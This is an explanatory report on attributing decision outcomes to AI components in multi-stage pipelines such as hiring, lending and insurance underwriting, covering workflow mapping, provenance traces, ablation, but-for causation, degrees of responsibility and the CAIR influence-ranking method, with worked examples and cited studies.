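# Where and how much AI components shape outcomes in multi-stage automated decision pipelines

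## What a multi-stage decision pipeline is, and what "influence" could mean

A multi-stage decision pipeline is a sequence or network of stages that produces a decision about a case, such as a loan application, a job application or a payment. Some stages are artificial intelligence (AI) models, while others are fixed rules, database searches or people. Because several stages handle each case, the decision alone does not show which of them produced it or how much an AI model affected it.

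Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, runs a seven-stage pipeline. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of it based on about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns a subset of the profiles it holds. The analyst picks a shortlist from that subset, and the employer interviews and hires. The software, the analyst and the employer all have some effect on who gets a job, but the available records are not enough to separate their effects, because the vendor does not disclose its matching logic and nobody records which candidates the search left out.

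### Components and their functions

A component is one working part of a pipeline: a model, a rule, a retriever, a gate or a person. Its function is the job it does. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) sorts the technical components into models, which predict or generate; algorithms, which supply fixed control logic; and tools, such as databases and code interpreters. The control logic determines which component processes an input, what context it receives and how the system combines the results, so an inventory of models alone will miss parts that can greatly affect the outcome.

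AI components in decision pipelines perform six main functions.

Retrieval fetches documents, records or candidates from a larger store, which limits what later stages can use. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in search systems, where a fast first stage cuts the collection to between 50 and 1,000 items and a slower, more accurate model reorders them. However accurate the slower model is, it cannot recover a relevant document that the first stage failed to fetch.

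Classification assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories. If a later stage receives only the category, without the evidence behind it, a mistaken category stays with the case.

Scoring assigns a number to a case, such as an estimated probability of fraud. A score affects the outcome only through the later steps that use it. An early score that several later components use is an upstream signal.

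Ranking puts cases or documents in order. Its effect depends on how far down the list the next stage goes. If a recruiter reads only the top ten of two hundred profiles, the ranking has in practice eliminated the other 190.

Routing selects which later component runs, and a component that a case never reaches does not influence the outcome of that case. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of systems that choose among several language models, distinguishes routers from cascades. A router picks one model for each query, while a cascade tries a small model first and escalates only when the answer looks inadequate. Routing can also send a case to either automatic approval or a queue for human review.

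Generation means writing text, such as a search query, a summary of a file or a letter giving reasons. A summary can change the outcome if a later stage reads it, but a letter that the system writes after the decision can only describe it.

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, combined several of these functions in a pipeline that accepts small-business insurance applications, rejects them or refers them to a human underwriter. They tested it on 635 synthetic applications. In one of their examples, a market leases 12,000 square feet and uses half for groceries, but the underwriting guidebook allows groceries only below 5,000 square feet. The pipeline has to retrieve that clause, calculate that the grocery area is 6,000 square feet, and then reject the application. The calculation is useless if the retriever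 returns the wrong clause, and it never happens if the first step treats the application as a clear acceptance. If neither the application nor outside data give the floor area, the pipeline should refer the application to an underwriter.

Besides these functions, a pipeline also contains rules, gates and people. A rule applies fixed logic. An override is a rule that can set the outcome regardless of what the other components output. A gate lets another component's output through or cancels it, and may itself be a model. Gravara and colleagues describe two related designs: a verifier, which checks a model's output and reruns the model if the output falls short, and a guardrail, which filters inputs or outputs for safety and compliance independently of the model. A judge, as the term is used for language models, classifies a case by giving a verdict and often generates reasons as well.

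People can occupy almost any position in a pipeline, not just a final step where they approve or correct what the software proposes. At Barcelona Activa, the analyst chooses the keywords before the search and the shortlist after it. The agency does not record the reasons for either choice.

### Filtering and cumulative pipelines

Pipelines also differ in what one stage hands to the next. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, a paper on how unfairness passes from stage to stage, gave a formal definition. Slightly simplified, a pipeline of *n* stages has decision functions f₁, …, fₙ and, between them, pass rules g₁, …, gₙ₋₁. Stage *t* computes its decision from the case *x* and, after the first stage, from some or all of the earlier decisions. The pass rule gₜ then turns that decision into 1 (continue) or 0 (stop):

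P(x) = the decision of fₙ, if every pass rule gives 1; otherwise FAIL.

In a filtering pipeline, every stage before the last is a yes-or-no decision, and only cases that get a yes move on. In hiring, the standard example, an employer decides whom to interview, then chooses among the people interviewed. In a cumulative pipeline, later stages build on earlier outputs. Bower and colleagues give the example of parole, where the board knows both the defendant's risk score and the sentence. One pipeline can do both, dropping some cases and passing the rest on with their scores. Some pipelines also loop. In mortgage lending, a credit score affects whether a person gets a loan, and past loans affect the credit score.

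This distinction matters for influence because a filter's rejections are final. If the interview stage admits only one or two candidates from a minority group, the hiring stage can hire at most those one or two from that group. In a cumulative pipeline, a later stage could disregard a bad early score, but finding out whether it does takes observation or experiment.

Final results are a poor guide to which stage produced an effect. In an example from the same paper, 100 qualified people apply, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority, and the company interviews 20 and hires 2. If the company gives minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview and then treats all interviewees alike, it interviews 15 majority and 5 minority candidates, and the expected hires are 1.5 majority and 0.5 minority. If it instead gives everyone the same chance of an interview and applies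 the threefold preference when hiring, it interviews 18 majority and 2 minority candidates, and the expected hires are again 1.5 and 0.5.

### Who needs to know

Engineers need to know which component to improve. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) describes a system that finds the right capability (roughly, a tool) for a query by retrieving 15 candidates from a registry and ranking them. The right one is among the 15 for about 56% of queries, and the ranker then puts it first about 70% of the time, so the system succeeds on about 39% of queries (0.56 × 0.70). Even a perfect ranker could not raise the total above 56%, and the paper concludes that further gains must come from retrieval. Yet it also found that one alternative retriever's 6.9-point advantage in retrieval did not carry through to the end result, so improving the stage that limits overall performance does not always improve the outcome.

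Security teams also need to know which component an attacker would have to fool and, after an incident, which one went wrong. The records may not show this. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a loan pipeline in which four AI agents handle credit, income, property value and the final underwriting decision. Each agent writes to its own database in its own format, and nothing links the four entries causally. An investigator who opens the credit record finds a score of 738 and a recommendation to go on to the income check, but cannot tell from that record whether the check took place.

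Auditors also face the problem that the component that explains a decision may not be the one that made it. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a pipeline for flagging illicit Bitcoin transactions, in which a language model writes justifications that cite regulations. They point out that a model can write a fluent justification for a decision made elsewhere in the pipeline. A pipeline can also score well on overall accuracy while its judge has no effect on the outcome, so accuracy does not show which component made the decision.

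People denied a loan, a job or a benefit need to know how AI influenced the decision so they can contest it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a business that uses covered technology in such a decision must explain the technology's role to the person within thirty days of an adverse outcome. The European Union's AI Act, as set out on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a similar right to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. Regulators also need an estimate of influence because Colorado's duties apply only where the technology "materially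 influences" the decision.

### A loan example

A fictitious lender has 1,000 applications. A fraud model scores each application, and a fixed rule flags it if the score is too high. A language-model judge reads the score and the rest of the file, and can also flag the application. The lender refuses an application if either the rule or the judge flags it.

The rule flags 100 applications for refusal and the judge flags 150. Both flag 80 of the same applications, so the lender refuses 100 + 150 − 80 = 170. The lender then reruns the same applications with the score hidden from the judge but still available to the rule. The judge now flags only 60.

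| Applications, out of 1,000 | Judge sees the score | Score hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule objects | 100 | 100 |
| Judge objects | 150 | 60 |
| Both object | 80 | 10 |

Chaughule and colleagues describe such a system with the following notation. Each component cᵢ produces an output oᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ), where paᵢ is the set of outputs the component reads and εᵢ is its randomness. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may answer differently when run again on the same input. A decision function *g* combines the outputs into a decision, d = g(o₁, …, oₙ). For the lender, *g* is "refuse if the rule or the judge flags the application".

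The trace of a case is the record of every component's output for that case. For one application, the trace might be a high score, an objection from the rule, an objection from the judge, and a refusal.

An outcome event is the result whose source we want to find. Formally, it is a set *A* of possible decisions, and Y_A equals 1 when the decision is in *A* and 0 otherwise. In the lender's example, the only event of interest is "refused". A pipeline that could also send applications to a loan officer would have another, "seen by a person". A component might be the source of one event but not the other, so a claim about influence is incomplete unless it specifies the event.

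An intervention replaces a component's output and lets the rest of the pipeline run. To switch a component off, an analyst replaces its output with a null policy, written νᵢ, which must be a value that the rest of the pipeline can accept. The natural choice is "no objection" for the lender's judge and rule, and letting everything through for a gate. The choice affects the result. If the lender's software treated a missing verdict as an objection, the lender would refuse all 1,000 applicants when the judge was switched off. Chaughule and colleagues therefore fix their null policies in advance and state them with each result. Hiding the score is also an intervention, which blanks out the fraud model's output for the judge but leaves it in place for the rule.

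How much, then, did the judge matter to the 170 refusals? The 80 applications to which both components objected are awkward for any simple answer. Take away the judge and the rule still refuses them; take away the rule and the judge still does. The drop from 150 objections to 60 raises a different difficulty, since part of what looks like the judge's own opinion may be the fraud score at second hand. Four views of influence deal with these difficulties in different ways:

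- A component's place in the workflow shows its influence, so what counts is that the judge sees every application and can cause a refusal on its own.
- Influence is what changes when a component is replaced, so the test is to switch the judge off and see which refusals become approvals.
- Influence is a share to be divided among components, so the judge and the rule split the credit for the refusals they both support, usually by a formula from game theory known as the Shapley value.
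- Influence must be followed along each path, so the fraud score's effect through the judge has to be separated from its effect through the rule.

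## The view that a component's place in the workflow shows its influence

An analyst who takes this view maps the pipeline and infers each component's influence from the map. The map shows which cases reach each component, what the component reads, passes on and drops, and who can overrule it. For the fictitious lender, it would show, for example, that the judge cannot overrule a flag from the rule.

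The best argument for mapping is that a workflow's structure is enough to answer some questions about influence, without an experiment. If a component's output cannot reach the decision, the component has no influence on it. For example, a component that writes a lender's letter of reasons after an application is refused has no influence on that refusal. Structure also shows which cases no person ever sees. If software screens out a job applicant before the first human stage, even a careful recruiter cannot rescue that applicant.

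Mapping is also often the only method available. An analyst who wants to switch a component off and compare the results needs a working pipeline and permission to interfere with it. Drawing a map requires neither, so an organisation can do it before installing a system, while the design is still easy to change. It can also map a system whose vendor keeps the model secret, because the map only has to show what enters and leaves the model.

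### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes one scheme for such maps. It divides the functions that designers can automate into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system can automate each class to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

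The AI functions fit this scheme fairly well. Retrieval acquires information, while classification and scoring analyse it. Ranking is analysis if a recruiter reads the whole list, but adding a cut-off at 50 makes it selection as well. At Barcelona Activa, the recruitment platform automates much of the acquisition and the analyst makes the selection. Such an organisation can truthfully say that a person chooses every shortlist, although software has determined which profiles that person chooses from.

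Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. A workflow map therefore has to show the work people will do once the AI is in place, which may differ from what they do now.

### Finding the components

An analyst will find it easiest to start where the system records the outcome event, such as "refused", and work backwards through everything that feeds into it.

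An analyst with access to the code and configuration can see the calls to models, the prompts, the order of the stages and the thresholds. A cut-off such as "pass the top 50" may be a single number in a configuration file, yet changing it could affect more applicants than replacing the model that ranks them.

Analysts can use code to find every route a case could take and execution traces to see which routes cases took. The traces matter in a pipeline with routers or cascades, where a large model may appear in the code but rarely run. Vendor documents describe components whose code the analyst cannot inspect. Interviews cover work that leaves no trace in software, such as a meeting where recruiters agree on a shortlist. These sources will sometimes conflict. If a manual describes a step as automatic but an employee says a colleague does it by hand, the analyst needs to find out which is right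 before drawing the map.

The analyst then records the same few facts about each component. For the lender, the result is short:

| Component | Reads | Passes on | Can it cause a refusal alone? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | The application | A score, to the rule and the judge | No | The judge may disregard the score; the rule always applies it |
| Rule | The score | An objection or none | Yes | Nobody |
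| Judge | The score and the rest of the file | An objection or none | Yes | Nobody |

No component removes an application before the others process it, so the rule and the judge both handle all 1,000. The fraud score is the only output that two components read, which makes it an upstream signal. The table includes no people, so software alone produced all 170 refusals.

### Data-flow records and tracing standards

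Drawing a map by hand takes time, and the map goes out of date when the system changes. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed that systems produce much of the necessary information themselves. Decision provenance means recording where data came from, where it went, how each component processed it and in what context, including the system's configuration and the actions of staff. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds business processes and the state of the workflow to that context. An investigator can use these records to follow one item of data through the system or to study how the whole system behaves.

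Singh and colleagues compare this to tracking goods through a supply chain. To show why it matters, they give the example of a faulty sensor whose reading sets off a series of failures so distant in time and place that nobody connects them to the sensor. The main obstacle is that visibility usually ends at the boundary between two pieces of software or two organisations. They suggest that organisations could require visibility by contract, as a condition of letting others use their data or services. A buyer who has not done so may be unable to trace the workflow into the vendor's systems.

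Software engineers already record part of this information in traces for debugging. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out common names for AI operations, including chat, retrieval, running a tool and invoking an agent, so an analyst can pick out calls to models without reading all the code. Because the content of those calls may be sensitive, the trace leaves out the messages the model received, the text it returned and the documents a search retrieved unless a developer chooses to record them. A default trace of the lender's pipeline could show that the judge ran, and on which model, but not whether it objected.

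Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* describes a rival set of labels that more closely matches the functions in a decision pipeline. Its eleven kinds include retriever, reranker, guardrail and evaluator, but not human reviewer. Arize also warns that automatic recording can miss ordinary code. If an application calls a model directly and the model returns a request to use a tool, the recorder captures the request but does not capture the tool running, so the developer has to add that span by hand. The lender's rule is also ordinary code, so an analyst who relied on an automatic trace might find the judge but miss the rule, which flags 100 applications.

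The naming standards are still changing. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* describes its conventions as stable and OpenTelemetry's as in development, though Arize has an interest in the comparison. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

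Inventories and registers can also help an analyst find components that nobody mentioned in an interview. An AI component inventory lists the models, datasets and outside services in a product, and a public algorithm register lists the systems that a government body uses. A list alone does not show the order of the components or who can overrule them, so it is only a starting point for a map of the workflow.

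### A recruitment tool at a municipality

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, used mapping to assess a commercial AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering installing. They drew on more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with the municipality's recruiters, hiring managers and technical staff and with the vendor's representatives, and on both organisations' documents. They built the maps in several rounds and checked them against what the people involved knew of the work.

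Each map is an information flow network. Its sites hold information, such as a CV, a score or a shortlist, and its channels are the operations that turn the contents of some sites into the contents of others. Formally, a network is N = ⟨S, C, ≥⟩, where S is the set of sites, C is the set of channels, and ≥ orders the sites so that every channel runs from earlier ones to later ones. A network therefore cannot contain a loop, so an analyst would have to draw a looping pipeline as a series of rounds.

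The upstream of a site *s*, written ↑(s), is *s* itself and every site that feeds it, directly or through others. The downstream, ↓(s), is *s* and every site that it feeds. The path from *a* to *b* is what the two have in common:

π(a, b) = ↓(a) ∩ ↑(b).

If the network contains no path from *a* to *b*, *a* does not reach *b*, so some questions about influence can be answered by checking for a path. For example, the network contains no path from a candidate's CV to the score, so the tool does not use the CV in scoring. The developers told the researchers that they had excluded CVs by design.

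The municipality's existing process for senior posts relies on people throughout. A recruiter and the hiring manager independently score each CV on a four-point scale, then meet to choose a shortlist. The shortlisted candidates take a personality test and have an interview, the recruiter checks their references, and the hiring manager makes the final choice. Nobody formally records the reasons for the shortlist.

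The vendor's tool first removes candidates who fail mandatory requirements. It then interviews the rest by chat, scores each answer separately with rules or fine-tuned language models, combines the scores and ranks the candidates. The vendor and the municipality together write a template that sets the questions, scoring methods and weights, so the municipality influences the ranking before any candidate applies.

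Mapping the tool also showed that people do some of the scoring a recruiter would expect software to do. The vendor sends a minority of candidates to human evaluators, and its output does not show which ones. The evaluators take earlier answers into account when scoring later ones, whereas the software scores each answer on its own. Two candidates with the same score may therefore have been assessed quite differently.

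Brännström and colleagues then considered three ways of combining the tool with the human process:

| Design | What the tool replaces | Who reaches a human decision-maker at the municipality |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal integration | The application step, with a check of mandatory requirements | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Assessment integration | The application step and the independent scoring by the recruiter and hiring manager | Everyone the tool has ranked, at the selection meeting |
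| Full integration | The application step, the independent scoring and the selection meeting | Only candidates above a ranking threshold |

The tool is the same in all three designs, but its place in the workflow differs. Under minimal integration, the staff still read and score the applications. Under assessment integration, they still hold the selection meeting, but they have the tool's ranking in front of them and haven't scored anyone themselves. The paper argues that this encourages them to defer to the ranking, because accepting it takes no effort, while departing from it means reading through the detailed scores. This is a plausible prediction from the design, but the researchers had no such meetings to observe.

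Under full integration, the ranking threshold determines which candidates go on to the personality test and interview and which are excluded. To find out who or what excluded a group, the researchers look at what lies upstream of it. They suggest picturing the result as a Sankey diagram, a flow diagram in which the width of each band represents the number of candidates. At every filter, one band continues and another leaves. Only the tool's channels lie upstream of the band that leaves at the ranking threshold, so the researchers conclude that AI judgment alone excludes these candidates and that no human assessor sees them.

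That conclusion needs two qualifications, based on the paper's own maps. The vendor's human evaluators may have scored the answers of some candidates below the threshold, so it is safer to say that nobody at the municipality sees those candidates. The check of mandatory requirements also comes before the ranking in every design, so even minimal integration excludes some people whom no recruiter has considered.

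The paper lists 24 questions about a decision for five roles and uses the maps to judge whether each role could answer them fully, partly or not at all. A recruiter can currently establish whether a candidate meets the criteria. With assessment integration, the recruiter could only partly do so, and with full integration, the recruiter could not do so at all for candidates below the threshold. The tool would sometimes make questions easier to answer. An HR manager currently cannot reconstruct from records how the staff reached a decision, because the shortlist meetings produce so few, but assessment integration would make this partly possible.

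A hidden route through a workflow also limits what anyone can conclude from the visible ones. Suppose an appeals assessor can see six components that feed a total score but knows nothing about a seventh route to the same total. The seventh might have overridden the other six, so the assessor cannot assume that any of them produced the score. The formal framework therefore excludes the six from the chain of explanation until someone describes the seventh.

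After the assessment, the municipality introduced logging for informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates its human evaluators had scored. Both changes came from examining the structure, before any candidate had gone through the combined process. The study is limited evidence about influence, though, because it covers only one municipality and three designs on paper. Brännström also co-owns the firm that was paid to carry out the assessment, although the firm was not paid for the research.

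A map can also be wrong about how people behave. In an example from the same paper, a hiring manager lets friends through the selection meeting more easily than other candidates. The map would show the friends passing the meeting like everyone else, when in effect they took a different route. Brännström and colleagues propose adding such a route to the map once someone notices the deviation, but noticing it requires evidence about actual cases.

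### A hiring funnel

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for five posts. An AI ranking passes the top 50 to a recruiter, who reads all 50 and hires five. The employer rejects 995 people, and the recruiter has never seen 950 of them:

950 / 995 ≈ 95%.

A Sankey diagram would show 950 applicants leaving at the AI ranking and 45 leaving at the recruiter's review. On this view of influence, the AI accounts for 95% of the rejections, and telling applicants that "a recruiter makes every hiring decision" would badly mislead them.

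Suppose the recruiter would have picked the same five people from all 1,000 applications. Then the ranking saved the recruiter from reading 950 applications but did not change who got a job.

A ranking that picked 50 applicants at random would look the same on the map as the one that changed nothing, because both drop 950 people at the same point. Yet of the five people the recruiter would have chosen from the full pool, the random ranking would pass an average of only 0.25 (5 × 50/1,000), so nearly all of the hires would be different. Graph centrality scores, which rate a component by its position among the connections in the map, have the same weakness if an analyst computes them from the map alone.

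The 95% figure also suggests more changed outcomes than are possible. With five posts to fill, the recruiter could have hired at most five of the 950 unseen applicants, so at least 945 of them would have been rejected anyway. Even the worst ranking can change the outcome for only ten people, the five who would otherwise have been hired and the five hired in their place.

A defender of mapping can reply that whether a person sees an application matters too, as well as whether the applicant is hired. The map gives a complete answer for that outcome, since the ranking alone determined that the recruiter would not see those 950 applicants. An applicant whose application nobody considered has a complaint whether or not she would have got the job. But for hiring, the map shows only that the ranking could have made a difference.

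### Why an early stage limits the later ones

The funnel does establish one thing about hiring. If the ranking passes only three of the five people whom the recruiter would have chosen from the full pool, the recruiter can hire at most three of those five. For any case that the pipeline ought to select,

P(selected) = P(passes the first stage) × P(selected, if it passes) ≤ P(passes the first stage).

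With more stages, the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage, given that the case has reached it, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. Retrieval therefore capped the success rate of the *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* system at about 56%.

The limit applies even if the first stage does its job well, because that job may differ from the later stage's. Bower and colleagues describe applicants who have the skills for a post but write poor CVs because nobody advised them how to write one. An interview stage that judges CVs accurately will reject these people, so they never reach the hiring stage, which could have identified their skills.

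A later stage can sometimes compensate for an earlier one for groups, though not for individuals. In the hiring example from Bower and colleagues, 10 of the 100 applicants belong to a minority. Suppose that minority applicants have only a third of the majority's chance of an interview, but three times the majority's chance of a job once interviewed. The expected hires are then 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, in proportion to the applicant pool, so on average the second stage cancels the effect of the first. But the expected number of minority candidates interviewed is only 0.71, so in at least 29% of hiring rounds there would be none for the second stage's preference to help.

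An employer can raise the limit by making the first stage less selective, for example by passing 200 applicants to the recruiter instead of 50, but the recruiter then has more to read. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how many suitable people the ranking currently drops. The map shows where they would be lost but not how many there are. To find that out, the employer has to look at some rejected applications, for instance by passing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants to the recruiter.

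## The view that influence is what changes when a component is replaced

On this view, a component influences a decision if a different output from it would have led to a different decision. An analyst tests this by changing the component and comparing the results with and without the change.

In the hiring funnel, an experiment could show whether the AI ranking affected who got a job, which the map could not. The employer would give the recruiter all 1,000 applications and see whether she still picked the same five people.

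The main argument for this view is that it measures a component's actual effect on outcomes, whereas a map shows only the effects the component could have. The view also does not rely on a language model's written reasons, because an analyst can change the model's verdict and see whether any refusals change.

The simplest version of this test is called an ablation, in which engineers remove a component and measure how much worse the system performs. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a typical ablation of a system that answers questions from public datasets, using separate agents to clarify the question, find data, analyse it and write a report. The researchers removed one agent at a time and left the coordinating agent to fill the gap. Without the analysis agent, the system lost between 76% and 100% of head-to-head comparisons with the full version, depending on the underlying model.

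Chaughule and colleagues object that an ablation gives only an average, so an auditor cannot use it to identify which component caused a particular decision. It also cannot distinguish a judge that independently agrees with a rule from one that copies the score the rule uses. The simple remedy for the first problem is to make the same comparison on a single case.

### What to put in the component's place

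Before running any test, the analyst has to decide what the other components will receive instead of the real output. There are four main choices, and for the lender's judge they give very different results:

| Replacement | What the analyst does | Decisions that change, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Disconnects the judge and leaves the software to cope | 70 or 830 |
| Null policy | Enters "no objection" for every application | 70 |
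| Contrary output | Reverses every verdict | 900 |
| Perfect output | Enters the correct verdict for every application | Unknown without the correct verdicts |

The effect of removing the judge depends on how the software treats a missing verdict. It may treat it as "no objection" and approve the 70 applicants whom only the judge flagged, or as an objection and refuse the 830 applicants whom the lender had approved. Replacing the judge with a null policy avoids this ambiguity.

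Reversing the judge's verdicts approves those same 70 applicants and refuses the other 830, which changes 900 decisions and leaves only the rule's 100 refusals in place. The 900 measures how far the judge could move outcomes, whereas the 70 measures what it contributes at present. If the judge never objected to anything, switching it off would change nothing, but reversing its verdicts would still change 900 decisions.

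Perfect output is for finding the weakest stage. It shows how much better the pipeline would do if one component made no mistakes.

### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

A component is a but-for cause of an outcome if this case would have ended differently without it, all else as it was. In the notation of Chaughule and colleagues, component cᵢ is a but-for cause of event *A* in case *x* if

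Y_A(x) ≠ Y_A(x; do(cᵢ = νᵢ)),

where do(cᵢ = νᵢ) means replacing the component's output with its null policy. The lender's rule and judge feed only the final decision, so the analyst can keep one at its recorded output while switching off the other. The fraud model is different, because the rule and the judge both read its score. They have to run again after the analyst changes it, or the change could never reach the decision.

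The 170 refusals fall into three groups:

| Who objected | Refusals | Rule switched off | Judge switched off | Rule's responsibility | Judge's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 20 | Approved | Refused | 1 | 0 |
| Judge only | 70 | Refused | Approved | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 80 | Refused | Refused | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing the rule would reverse 20 refusals, and removing the judge would reverse 70. The other 80 refusals, nearly half of the total, have no but-for cause, because both components rejected the applicant and either rejection was enough. It would be absurd to conclude that neither component contributed to them.

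The degree of responsibility deals with such cases. For a given component, it equals 1/(1+k), where *k* is the smallest number of other components that the analyst must change before that component makes the difference. For the 80 applicants, the judge's objection determines the outcome once the analyst switches off the rule, so *k* = 1 and the judge's responsibility is 1/2, as is the rule's. If a third component had also objected, each would have a responsibility of 1/3. A but-for cause has *k* = 0 and a responsibility of 1.

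The refusal must still stand after the preparatory changes, as long as the component under test keeps its real output. This condition stops the judge from being held responsible for the 20 applications that only the rule flagged, because with the rule switched off, the judge's "no objection" would not have kept those applicants out.

The calculation needs a complete trace. The pipeline that Chaughule and colleagues audited stored one gate's result only when the gate fired, so they calculated responsibility under every value consistent with the record and reported the range. An auditor with incomplete logs should do the same instead of guessing the missing output.

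Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. If the lender refused an application only when both components objected, switching off either one would prevent the refusal, so each would have a responsibility of 1 for it.

Approvals need a different test, because an approved application already has "no objection" from both components and substituting the null policy leaves it unchanged. To find out whether the judge could have stopped an approval, the analyst has to replace the judge's "no objection" with an objection.

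### Finding the weakest stage

Perfect-output tests suit systems that retrieve documents and then generate an answer, because people can find the correct document in advance. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) matched multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam with passages that support the right answers. They then tested language models on each question with no passage, with a passage that a retriever chose from about 900,000, and with the correct passage.

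| Share of bar exam questions answered correctly | No passage | Retrieved passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.73% | 50.23% | 62.76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.84% | 42.46% | 57.38% |

Both are small models from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but comparing the columns is still useful. Removing the retriever lowers GPT-4o-mini's score by only half a percentage point, but replacing it with a perfect one would raise the score by 12.5 points. An ablation alone would therefore wrongly suggest that retrieval hardly matters to this model. The real retriever had little influence because it was bad at this task, with the correct passage among its first ten results for only 14% of questions.

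The last column also shows that GPT-4o-mini got 37% of the questions wrong even when given the correct passage, errors that better retrieval could not fix. The relative influence of the retriever and the generator also depends on the task. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, retrieved passages raised the same model's accuracy by 23.53 points, to 71.71%.

Longer pipelines need more replacements. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) divides answering a technical question into recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and composing the answer. The model first does all three itself, then receives the correct facts, and then receives the correct conclusions. The gain at each step shows how much the system was losing in the replaced stage. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) uses a full factorial design, testing every retriever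 with every generator, which can reveal whether a better retriever helps some generators more than others.

An engineer can find the weakest stage and still not know how to repair the pipeline. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service agent in which four modules rewrite the query, plan, choose a tool and write the response. They replaced each module's output with that of a stronger model and measured how far an index of failures fell. The router, which chooses the tool, was the weakest module by this measure. Replacing its output lowered the index by 1.02, compared with 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the response writer and 0.36 for the query rewriter.

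Yoon and Kim then tried to repair modules by adding five examples of corrected mistakes to the prompt. At the router, this made the agent worse with two of the three models tested. The failure index rose by 0.24 when GPT-4o-mini ran the modules and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32b, but barely changed with Llama 4 Scout. At the query rewriter, the index fell with all three models, although none of the improvements was individually statistically significant. Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes and performed worse when those mistakes changed. A pattern across three models is too little evidence to establish this.

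Supplying the router's correct output still produced the largest improvement with GPT-4o-mini. A perfect-output test therefore shows how much the pipeline could improve if one stage were perfect, but a real repair produces imperfect output and may not achieve any of that improvement.

### Ranking agents with contrary outputs

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents in a workflow by their influence on its final output. The user supplies a set of typical queries, one for each function of the workflow. For each query, CAIR runs the workflow normally and records each agent's input and output. A language model then rewrites one agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response to that agent's input. The workflow continues with the rewritten output, and CAIR repeats the process for the next agent.

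CAIR measures changes in text by turning each text into a vector and taking one minus the cosine similarity, so that texts with the same meaning score close to 0. It calculates this distance for the final output (FOC) and for the agent's own output (AOC), and combines them into an adjusted output change:

OC = FOC − AF × AOC.

The formula includes the deduction because a more drastic rewrite should have a larger effect. AF is the share of the run remaining, including the rewritten agent, so it is 3/4 for the second of four agents. If the final output changed by 0.50 and that agent's own output by 0.40, then OC = 0.50 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.20.

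A rewritten output can also send the case to different agents. CAIR measures this workflow change (WC) as the edit distance between the two sequences of agents, which is the number of additions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The influence score is a weighted sum:

score = α × OC + β × WC,

with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 in the experiments. If an agent runs several times, CAIR keeps its highest score. For a new query, it looks up the most similar typical query and reuses that ranking, so it does not have to repeat the experiment while the user waits. Giloni and colleagues propose using the rankings to decide where to place safeguards, among other things.

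They tested CAIR on 30 workflows with 230 functions and compared it with two graph centrality scores. Betweenness counts how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others, and the eigenvector score depends on how central an agent's neighbours are. The table gives the share of functions for which each method named the most influential agent correctly:

| Type of workflow | CAIR | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
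|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of agents | 35% | 29% | 48% |
| Orchestrator that calls agents as needed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Router that picks one of several chains | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 76% | 43% | 49% |

The overall figures make CAIR look somewhat better than it is, because nearly all of its advantage comes from the router workflows, where the agents that run depend on the query. This makes sense, since a fixed map is most informative when a workflow always takes the same route. All three methods were always right about the orchestrator workflows, and CAIR lost to the eigenvector score on simple chains. CAIR also did better at the whole ranking, but it matched the reference ranking completely for only 29% of functions.

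"Correctly" here means in agreement with another estimate, because nobody knows the true ranking. To build this reference ranking, the researchers ran at least 150 queries for each function, trained a conventional statistical model to predict the final output from how much each agent had changed its input, and ranked the agents by their importance to that model. When they asked people to choose between the two rankings where they differed, people usually preferred CAIR's. This is encouraging for CAIR, but it also means the reference is sometimes wrong.

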